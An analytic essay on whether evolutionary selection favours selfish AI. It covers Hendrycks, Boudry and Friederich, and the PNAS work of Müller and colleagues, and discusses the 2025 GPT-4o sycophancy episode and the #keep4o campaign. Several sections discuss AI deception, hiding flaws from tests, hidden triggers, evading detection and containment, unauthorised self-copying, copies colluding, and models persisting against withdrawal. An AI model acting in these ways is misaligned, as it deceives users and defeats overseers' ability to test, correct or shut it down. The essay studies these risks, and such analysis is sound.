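"Selfish" does not mean quite the same thing as "commercially successful", since a program can sell well and harm nobody. But the definition covers two kinds of harm. If a translation program puts translators out of work, it spreads because it translates well, and the lost jobs are a side effect. If it hides its mistakes, the deception itself helps it spread. One way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether the trait would still spread if the people choosing the program knew about it. Buyers know that automation eliminates jobs and buy it anyway, but they would avoid a translation program that they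 knew was hiding errors. Plenty of evidence shows that useful AI sells and displaces workers, but it does not support the more alarming part of the conclusion, that deceptive AI will win.

Hendrycks also concedes in an appendix that selfish agents don't necessarily seek power or preserve themselves. An agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or by dying for its relatives, and elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. So even if selection favours selfish AI, the claim that AI will grab power or resist shutdown needs further support.

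### From marketing assistant to loss of control

Hendrycks gives some of those reasons in a scenario he labels speculative. A company's AI system spends a year producing advertisements from detailed instructions. Its managers then find it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes and leave the rest to the system. The company gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out these open-ended requests. People check its work carefully at first, but stop after months without a correction. Companies that delegate in this way outcompete those that refuse.

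The users also attach constraints to their systems, such as "don't break the law". Less scrupulous companies change this to "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with the looser rule has more options, so it performs better and other companies copy it. Some systems become hard to remove because power grids, financial markets or people's private lives depend on them. Others take on human traits that win them sympathy, and governments may grant them rights. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps making thousands of modifications an hour, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter.

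The step about constraints is weaker than it looks, because extra options help only if using them carries little risk. Suppose a rule-breaking system leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that a law-abiding system leaves, but none if it is caught. It does better on average only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. Copies of the same model also share a reputation, which increases the risk. If a thousand identical instances each run an independent 0.1% risk of exposure, and one exposure is enough for customers to abandon the model, the model has only a 37% chance of surviving. It then leaves an average of 0.44 copies for every 1.0 that the law-abiding system leaves.

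Hendrycks replies that punishment favours agents that can tell when someone is watching. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people with such tendencies restrain themselves when they would be caught. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions only during the official test. An AI system that behaved well only under observation could push its risk of exposure back below the break-even point. Whether the looser rule wins therefore depends on how good people become at catching violations compared with how good AI systems become at hiding them, and the scenario assumes an answer.

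### Competition among firms and selection on traits

Hendrycks bases his claim about competition partly on the history of AI research. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Researchers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform far better but which nobody fully understands. He also imagines military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but expect certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. Such leaders may well take the gamble. Both examples make it plausible that competition leads people to accept risks they would rather avoid.

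But competition between developers can be fierce without selecting on the traits of their AI systems. If one company triples its sales while its rival goes bankrupt, but their assistants deceive users equally often, the Price equation's selection term for deceptiveness is zero. In a larger market where customers choose based on price, and price is unrelated to deceptiveness, the term will be close to zero on average.

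Competition may even reduce the variation that selection needs. When every laboratory switches to a more powerful and more opaque method at about the same time, none of them gains on the others, and the change appears in the transmission term. This weakens the case for the evolutionary mechanism more than the worry behind it, because opaque systems are no safer when they spread by imitation. The intensity of the AI race is therefore a poor measure of how fast selection is making AI more selfish.

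Hendrycks answers that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all commercial AI development is in effect natural selection. People who compare AI development to domestication dispute this. Even if he is right, selection may not favor selfish AI, because buyers also reward honesty when they can detect it.

### When selection favours cooperation

Natural selection has produced a good deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms responsible would protect humans. One is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

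$$rb>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ their relatedness, roughly how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the same gene. (Hendrycks states this condition the wrong way round, but his conclusion survives the correction.) People don't carry heritable variants of AI systems, so $r$ is zero between them and no benefit to a human would be large enough. Between two identical copies of an AI system $r$ is 1, so selection could favour any sacrifice that gave the other copy more than it cost. Kinship might therefore make AI systems loyal to one another, for instance by covering up each other's mistakes, which is no comfort to the people supervising them.

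Reciprocity is more promising. In the standard model, helping a partner who will return the favour benefits the helper if the chance of meeting again exceeds $c/b$, where $c$ is what the helper loses and $b$ is what the partner gains. If the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 4, the chance must exceed 25%. Hendrycks accepts this but thinks reciprocity will protect people only as long as they have something to offer. He observes that humans seldom cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AI systems might have as little reason to cooperate with humans.

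At present, though, people own the computers and order nearly all the copies, so an AI lineage without customers dies out. Its position is more like a sheepdog's than like a human's among ravens. Very unequal partnerships also exist in nature. The algae inside reef-building corals supply them with as much as 90% of the organic material they make, in return for shelter and some of the compounds they need. Hendrycks also mentions corals, but he expects that people would have to impose any such dependence artificially, for example by designing AI systems that work properly only if humans are doing well. He expects that evolution would then tend to undo it.

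Even a perfectly selfish agent will cooperate if it benefits from doing so, as Hendrycks acknowledges in the case of humans. The conclusion that selfish AI will act against human interests therefore needs the further premise that AI systems will gain more by ignoring or exploiting people than by trading with them. That may become true if AI systems can run the economy without human help, but it doesn't follow from natural selection, and it is the premise that most needs evidence.

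Enforcement can work without kinship or mutual need. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how humans band together to restrain would-be tyrants, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Fines, inspections and lost contracts similarly lower the fitness of AI systems that harm people. Hendrycks's proposed remedies depend on this effect. He claims only that selfish systems will win without such efforts.

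### Cowen's request for a model

Much of the dispute depends on quantities that Hendrycks never estimates. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he could not see why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had not offered one. He wanted any such model to include two mechanisms.

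One of Cowen's arguments was that AI would evolve to please people, at least for a while, because people copy and recommend the systems that please them. For example, they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness in a research assistant and doubts that everyone else does, though some buyers may want it.

The other was the principal-agent contract, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully observe. Suppose a landowner charges a farmer a fixed rent and lets him keep the whole crop. A farmer who doesn't mind risk will work as hard as is worthwhile, because he keeps everything the extra work produces. A farmer who fears a bad harvest will want some guaranteed pay, and will work a little less hard once he has it. Cowen suggested that AI agents might respond to contracts in the same way, and that people would select against agents that shirked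 altogether by no longer investing in them.

The contract idea assumes that an AI system wants something people can offer it, and that it can't simply take that thing. Neither assumption is obvious. The idea about pleasing people is sounder, but it doesn't clearly favour Cowen. Hendrycks had listed both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that would help an AI system spread. He had also warned that training AI on human approval could produce a "yes man". A model would have to include how well users can tell real usefulness from the appearance of it. The complaint that nobody has a formal model of AI evolution was a fair criticism of the 2023 paper, but it is out of date because Harris, and Lo and Zhao, have since built such models.

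### GPT-4o and its defenders

In April 2025 OpenAI inadvertently tested how well users can tell the difference. On 24 and 25 April it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and the new version was much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

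OpenAI failed to prevent the flattery at two points, during training and in testing before the launch. In training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

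Training adjusted a single model, so only the launch decision was a choice between variants. OpenAI released the flattering version to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT because users in a small trial had approved of it. If OpenAI is right that such behaviour can encourage emotional over-reliance and risky decisions, the update spread at its users' expense and was selfish by Hendrycks's definition. It also belongs to the more worrying kind, because OpenAI would not have released it if it had understood what users were approving of.

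But OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week, even though it had plenty of competitors and its trial users had liked the new version. This is some evidence against the claim that competition overpowers safety. The flattery was blatant, though, and a subtler version that raised approval by the same amount might have stayed. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

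Long-term satisfaction also brings difficulties. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. They were defending the version of GPT-4o that had remained in service, not the April update, which had been gone for months. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

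The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, until OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from the whole period. Of the roughly 23,000 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way it responded, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, all campaigning to keep the model, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users thought. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

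Hendrycks predicted this kind of reaction in 2023, writing that charming AI systems would win people's affection and that proposals to destroy them would cause outrage. He counted this as selfish behaviour. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar warning from another researcher, who regarded the attachment itself as a safety concern. GPT-4o's manner did help it persist, but it is much less clear that it did so at anyone's expense. One user in Lai's sample credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression, and if many others benefited too, the relationship was closer to reciprocity than to exploitation. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether the campaigners were better or worse off for using it. A survey of long-term satisfaction would not have settled the question, because the campaigners would probably have rated GPT-4o highly in either case.

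OpenAI says the fans' feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got personality improvements and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The model this small minority preferred is no longer in ChatGPT, but some of its manner passed to models with far more users. In the Price equation this counts as transmission, because developers put that manner into the later models.

The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that AI systems are selected for pleasing users, but weaker evidence that they are selected for selfishness. The two kinds of selection briefly coincided in the April update because the company had judged the model by how much people liked it in a short trial.

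### Hendrycks's counter-measures

Some of Hendrycks's proposed remedies would change the AI systems themselves. Developers could give them objectives that reflect several moral theories, using a simulated "moral parliament" in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility and the delegates bargain over what to do. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that vetoes immoral actions even when nobody is watching. They could also build tools that inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception. He doesn't think honesty alone would be enough, since an honest system could still misjudge a dangerous plan as safe.

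Such measures affect what developers pass on to the next generation. If a measure makes a system less competitive, selection will work against that measure, and Hendrycks expects other developers to leave it out. His institutional proposals would instead change which systems spread. He wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate aircraft, whose designs they must approve before they enter service, and he urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that would act together against any system trying to seize power. It would fail if one member became stronger than the rest combined, or if the AI members colluded against humans. Hamilton's rule suggests that identical copies would be the most likely to collude, which is a reason to build such a coalition from unrelated lineages.

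Hendrycks admits that each of these measures has holes and hopes that several together will cover most of them. He also advises against granting AI systems rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems persist. The #keep4o campaign suggests that this advice may be too narrow. In Wu's sample, 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights and legitimate interests, such as choice and fair treatment. If customers had a legal right to keep the model they prefer, withdrawing a harmful model would be just as hard as if the model itself had that right.

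## Domestication or wild selection

A population can evolve by natural selection and become steadily more convenient for its owners. Farmed chickens meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, chicks resemble their parents, and the hens a farmer keeps leave more offspring than those the farmer slaughters. Thousands of years of this selection have not made chickens dangerous to people. Hendrycks's first premise, that natural selection acts on AI systems, therefore does not by itself establish his conclusion that the winners will work against people. Whether AI becomes more convenient for its owners depends on who controls its reproduction and whether they can keep that control.

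### More and less Darwinian populations

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed placing populations on several scales instead of asking whether they meet a definition. At one end are paradigm cases, which can evolve useful new structures. At the other are marginal cases, in which something like selection happens but little comes of it. O'Connor (2012), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review named after the book, lists five of the scales:

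| Scale | What it measures | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Improvements disappear faster than they accumulate |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much individuals differ | Selection has little to act on |
| Competitive interaction (α) | How far one individual's reproduction comes at another's expense | Different types can grow side by side |
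| Continuity (C) | Whether small changes in an individual make small changes in its fitness | The population gets stuck on poor designs |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | Whether success comes from an individual's own features or from luck and location | Changes are mostly random |

The cells of an animal's body show how a population can move along these scales. Their single-celled ancestors competed with one another. Body cells still divide and still differ slightly, but however well a skin cell divides, it has no descendants in the animal's offspring, because only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. A cell's success now depends on its location, so S is low, and competition among the cells has weakened too. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing". *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with the same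 title as the book, discusses the exception of cancer, in which the cells of a tumour compete again.

O'Connor mainly doubts that anyone could measure a population's position on Godfrey-Smith's scales. She imagines one population in which small changes always have moderate effects on fitness, and another in which half of the possible changes have no effect and the other half have drastic effects. Both could get the same average score for continuity, although they would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith replies that the scales are a "heuristic device" and that scoring populations as high or low may be enough, but O'Connor points out that it isn't obvious which of her two populations should count as high.

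AI agents look much like her second population. Rewording an agent's prompt may change almost nothing, while one bad edit to its code can stop it from working, as happened to about half the child agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A single score for how Darwinian AI is would therefore mean little. The scales are more useful as a list of ways AI might differ from animals.

### Breeding for docility

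Boudry and Friederich use the scales in this way in *The Selfish Machine?* to answer Hendrycks, arguing that AI development is far from the paradigm cases. They say it is unclear whether new variants will come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. AI may also change in large leaps, while evolution in nature mostly happens in small steps, and developers borrow parts from other lineages. They think the most important difference is that intelligent people choose which systems reproduce and can foresee some of the consequences.

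Godfrey-Smith called his list of five scales incomplete, so Boudry and Friederich can add foresight to it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had rated human culture by how far people design it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Low heredity or continuity makes selection bad at building adaptations of any kind, including docility, whereas foresight affects which adaptations it builds. Pedigree dogs are tame because breeders preferred tame ones, and the breeders succeeded only because dogs vary in temperament and pass it on. So the case for expecting docile AI depends on who does the selecting and what they want, and the claim that AI is a marginal Darwinian population adds almost nothing to it.

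Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. The two philosophers expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, much as dog breeders killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people.

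They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI is under natural selection. He then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. The charge is fair but limited. Hendrycks also argues separately that competition leaves developers little real choice, but that is a claim about markets, and Lewontin's conditions don't help establish it.

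The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information to others' detriment. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for a system that has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. They grant that cocker spaniels' genes could be described as manipulating breeders with floppy ears, but they find this description unnecessary because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. This part of the dispute is about words, since an assistant that spreads by flattering its users is selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs.

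Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality would likewise produce systems that are both domesticated and deadly. The analogy supports the claim that AI will tend to have the traits its breeders select for, so Boudry and Friederich still have to show that market competition makes breeders select for safe traits.

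Boudry and Friederich draw their evidence from older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode its safety standards, but it became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. However, plane crashes are obvious, and investigators can usually work out who was at fault. An AI system that gives slightly worse advice to please its users leaves no such clear evidence. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has so many uses and its makers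 understand it poorly. But they see no reason why either difficulty should favour selfishness in particular.

### What they concede about feral AI

Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own are feral. AI systems would be feral in a similar sense if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, would expect some of these systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The process could begin by accident or because somebody deliberately set up the competition. Boudry later wrote in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point.

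A feral population starts with the traits its breeders gave it. Escaped AI systems might therefore be docile at first, and selection would need time to change them. The time needed would depend on how quickly they reproduce and how much their copies vary.

Boudry and Friederich add that evolution among escaped AI systems might still not be blind. Sufficiently intelligent systems would plan their own development, and they ask why such systems would submit to bumbling trial and error. However, planning within each lineage doesn't end selection between lineages. Companies plan too, and the ones whose plans fail still go bankrupt. If a thousand escaped lineages each carefully designed their successors, the lineages that ended up with the most computers would become the most common, even if no one had planned that outcome. Moreover, the systems' foresight would protect people only if the systems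 cared about them.

### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, presents a less reassuring view. It was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

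Boudry treats these as new names for domestication and ferality. According to him, the PNAS paper's examples of breeding include genetic algorithms (a 1960s technique in which a program generates variants of a solution and keeps the best) and more recent searches for better prompts and models. Its examples of ecosystems include Tierra, the simulation in which parasites appeared without anyone designing or scoring them.

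Each scenario combines control over whether a population can reproduce with control over what it is selected for, and people can have one without the other. People owned the computer on which Tierra ran and could have switched it off at any moment, but they set no target for its programs. A model that anyone can download combines the two differently, because people make every copy but no one decides what the whole population should be selected for. Much of the later argument is about whether such a population is more like domesticated dogs or Tierra's programs.

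Müller and colleagues consider ecosystems dangerous because selfish replication "reliably" produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies. The virus has no intelligence, but it evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects, so an AI system would not have to match human intelligence to do harm. The summary also points out that AI systems use resources that people need, so an efficient self-copier would sooner or later divert some that are vital to human survival.

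### Why imperfect containment breeds resistance

The most distinctive argument in the PNAS paper is that imperfect containment of such a population favors whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a million copies of an unwanted program are running, and ten of them happen to have a heritable trait that helps them evade a detection tool. Each time defenders use the tool, it deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of those with the trait. The survivors then multiply until there are a million again.

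| Use of the tool | Hidden copies beforehand | Share of all copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99.9% |
| Second | about 8,900 | 99.1% |
| Third | about 890,000 | 20% |

The tool's effectiveness against each type of program did not change. The tool failed the third time because its first two successes had removed nearly all the hidden copies' competitors.

The result assumes that some copies differ in a heritable way that affects detection, and that the survivors can multiply again. If all million copies were identical and stayed that way, the tool would delete 99.9% of them every time, so defenders benefit from anything that keeps the copies identical. Combining measures also helps. If one copy in 100,000 can evade each of two tools, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one copy in ten billion can evade both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same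 reason.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the principle too broadly when it says that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape. Escape is favoured only if the escapees leave more descendants than the animals that stay. Farmers have kept cattle behind imperfect fences for thousands of years without making them better at escaping, because a cow that gets out is usually caught, and if she keeps doing it, the farmer may decide not to breed from her. The principle therefore applies to AI with full force once systems can survive and copy themselves outside their owners' control. While they can't, a company that deletes a misbehaving model is selecting against the misbehaviour, as the farmer does with the cow.

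Boudry accepts that the antibiotic argument applies to feral AI. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how well domestication will hold before AI becomes feral, and how bad things would get afterwards. They have debated this in essays and in PNAS, which published his commentary together with their reply in July 2026.

### Many selectors

In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that he and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model cheaply, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which variants spread. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

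Boudry replies that husbandry was never centralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He argues that having many different selectors even makes one selfish type less likely to take over, since dogs have evolved in so many directions.

Dog breeds differ enormously in size, coat and temperament, but nearly all of them tolerate people, because nearly every breeder wanted that. When many people do the selecting, the traits they disagree about vary and the traits they all like become uniform. This is worrying if a harmful trait suits people with quite different aims. For instance, a fraudster, a hobbyist attached to a withdrawn AI model and a company evading a ban might all prefer copies that are hard to remove. Together they would be breeding AI to escape human control, even if none of them intended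 to.

Boudry's mention of unconscious selection also weakens his case. Darwin used the term for breeders who change a population without meaning to, and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The argument for docile AI depends on selectors who foresee what they are producing. Users who keep whichever assistant feels nicest select without that foresight, like a farmer who eats his worst hens without considering how this will change the flock.

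The argument over who controls whom is about words, as is the choice between calling a crowd of selectors "breeders" or "an ecology." Müller and colleagues ask who was in charge when people bred cannabis for more of its active ingredient. Boudry answers that such cases, like cigarettes designed to be addictive, come from human motives such as profit, and that talk of selfish AI adds nothing. Both sides agree that the cannabis got stronger because buyers wanted it stronger. Their factual disagreement is about whether many selectors will push AI in different directions or the same one. Records of how safeguards in popular open-weight models change as successive users modify the models would be relevant evidence.

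### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI is like livestock. Breeders selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect whether people could control them. People select AI for cognitive ability, and humans gained control of animals through their greater cognitive ability. Selecting for it could therefore erode people's control over AI, even if everyone doing the selecting means well.

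Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster, yet are no harder to control. He says a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, so someone has to program it in or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

A chess program's playing strength, like a cow's milk yield, has no bearing on whether people can control it. The program can only choose moves, and its skill gives it no means of deceiving its owner or getting into another computer. Müller and colleagues worry about abilities such as writing software and persuading people, which companies now deliberately improve. Boudry and Friederich's own paper also undermines the comparison with chess programs. They describe a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how it interacts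 with the world, and they expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

Müller and colleagues argue mainly that selection for intelligence gives AI systems the means to escape, while Boudry argues that it gives them no motive. He is right that ability alone doesn't make anything rebel. But he leaves out training as a possible source of motives, and a person could supply one by giving a capable system a goal that is easier to reach by evading control. To settle this factual disagreement, researchers would have to compare more and less capable systems trained in the same way and see whether the more capable ones were harder to correct.

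### Judging AI by its behaviour

Boudry has some evidence that domestication is working. He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on alignment tests and that competition has given companies a reason to build better alignment tools. In their reply, Müller and colleagues question how much such tests can show. They say that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

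Part of the difficulty is that a system performs far more tasks in use than in testing. If it fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding no such failure. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail this way about a hundred times a day.

Variants can also pass a test without doing what the breeder wanted. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on digital evolution, gives examples from GenProg, a system that evolves computer programs. One program deleted the target file, after which the test gave every program a perfect score. Another was supposed to use little processing power, so it slept forever. People controlled reproduction completely in both cases, but their tests didn't measure what they wanted.

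Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, breeding dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich also describe in their joint paper what could go wrong, as when a dormant gene made new potato varieties poisonous.

The potatoes show that people can domesticate what they don't understand if their failures are small. A poisonous variety sickened some of the people who ate it, and growers could return to an older one. A widely used AI model reaches far more people, and every copy has the same fault, so the precedent provides little evidence about rare and very large failures. The word "inevitably" in the reply from Müller and colleagues is also open to challenge, because researchers have made some progress in reading the internal workings of language models, which medieval farmers could not do with seeds.

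Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and control makes the problem worse. An assistant that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise but tedious to use. Buyers may prefer one that asks less often, and a breeder who wants customers will then select for that trait.

### Deception without a reproductive stake

The PNAS paper, as Boudry quotes it, also claims that AI systems already show deceptive skill and that some hidden triggers survive ordinary safety training. A hidden trigger is an input that sets off behaviour the system doesn't otherwise show. If this is common, the people selecting AI systems can't tell which ones are safe.

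Boudry thinks "deception" is the wrong word for a language model's lies. In biology, he says, deception means sending false information to aid one's own survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't intend to mislead birds with its wing markings, but its genes become more common if the markings fool them. In his view, a language model that lies gains no reproductive advantage from being believed and is only continuing the kind of story people have often written. He and Friederich had already conceded that an intelligent, selfish system might hide its motives from the people selecting it, but replied that this assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain.

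That reply rebuts the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it fails if training sometimes produces an unwanted tendency for other reasons. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have such a tendency and 10 of those conceal it. The company catches 90 and discards them. This domestication reduces the tendency from 10% of the models to 1.1%, but the 10 that still have it all conceal it, so the next round of the same test will catch none of them.

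Müller and colleagues answer that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. Whether deception evolved or came from training, it gives an AI system leverage over people. The system might use that leverage to gain other abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation, so deception might come before evolution and help to start it.

Whether an AI system had a reproductive stake makes no difference to someone it misled, so the argument over the definition can be set aside. The factual question is whether misleading behaviour affects which models developers keep. Boudry says it makes them less likely to keep a model, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. This is plausible for deception that someone notices. But trial users liked the flattering update to GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept it for a few days.

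Boudry and Friederich set a higher standard for a truly Darwinian account. Selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers managing to select against it, and they see no compelling reason to expect that. Neither the GPT-4o episode nor the example of the 1,000 models meets this standard. But they acknowledge that a single generation of undetected deception could do a lot of harm, even though natural selection would not be the cause.

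### Computer viruses as a precedent

If some AI systems go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, and he considers computer viruses the closest precedent. A hacker who writes a new virus has the advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. Yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and decades of computer viruses have produced nothing truly catastrophic. He expects docile AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

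This precedent fits badly with what he and Friederich wrote earlier. They listed most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves but have no source of new variation. People write the new versions, as Farmer and Belin had also observed. If viruses hardly evolve, decades of dealing with them have given people little experience with evolving software.

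The precedent is still relevant because human programmers are more inventive than random mutation, so defenders have already coped with an intelligent opponent. But they haven't faced one that rewrites itself between infections, on thousands of machines at once, without a programmer who needs to sleep or might be arrested. As Boudry says, the defenders would have AI too, but it would help them only if the domesticated systems are as docile as he thinks.

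Boudry also draws comfort from biology. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, predators rarely eat all their prey, and viruses often become less lethal. These patterns depend on the attacker needing its victim, since a parasite that kills every host dies out as well. Feral AI would need people for as long as they ran the power stations and repaired the computers. If it stopped needing them, it would be more like a competitor for electricity and land than a parasite, and competitors do drive one another extinct. Boudry mentions the large animals that prehistoric humans wiped out, but replies that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would have to contend with domesticated AI. In his view, feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

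### How near the ecosystem scenario is

Everyone in this debate thinks that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning the release of agents that copy themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close such evolution is. Müller and colleagues say that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of their examples, but he correctly objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents reproduce.

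Müller and colleagues have better evidence from experiments, reported in preprints, in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. The experiments and the break-in make escape harder to dismiss as a remote possibility. But for an ecosystem to form, the escaped systems would also have to find computers to run on, pass on their differences to their copies, and multiply faster than defenders removed them.

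A feral AI population grows only if each copy produces an average of more than one new copy before someone deletes it, which is a demanding condition. At an average of 0.8, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 12 in twenty generations. At 1.2, it grows to about 38,000. Even a shrinking population poses some risk if its copies vary, because a single variant with an average above 1.0 can start to spread before the population dies out. Demonstrations of self-copying show that AI systems can produce a copy, which is necessary for growth, but they don't measure this average under real conditions, where defenders are working to stop the copies.

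Part of the dispute over timing concerns an analogy with COVID-19 that has no bearing on how near feral AI is. Müller and colleagues asked in PNAS whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for an immensely long time, whereas people have controlled AI for its entire existence. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They agreed about the virus's history but said they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

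A virus that jumps from bats to humans has already spent ages evolving to infect animals. An AI system that escaped tomorrow would have no such ancestry, which supports Boudry's view that it would at first be poorly adapted to life in the wild. It might make up for this with abilities its developers had given it for other purposes, such as finding weaknesses in software. How much a feral AI would need to evolve to become dangerous therefore depends on what it could already do when it escaped. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful for this kind of question, but warn that regulators can't act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

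## What mathematical models of AI evolution predict

Three models from 2026 partly provide what Cowen asked for. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors. Lo and Zhao model whether AI systems that depend on people will evolve to help them and, in a separate model, how fast AI behaviour can change once the systems search for their own improvements. All three derive their results from assumptions, so judging them mostly means identifying which assumption produces which result.

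### A tree of self-designed programs

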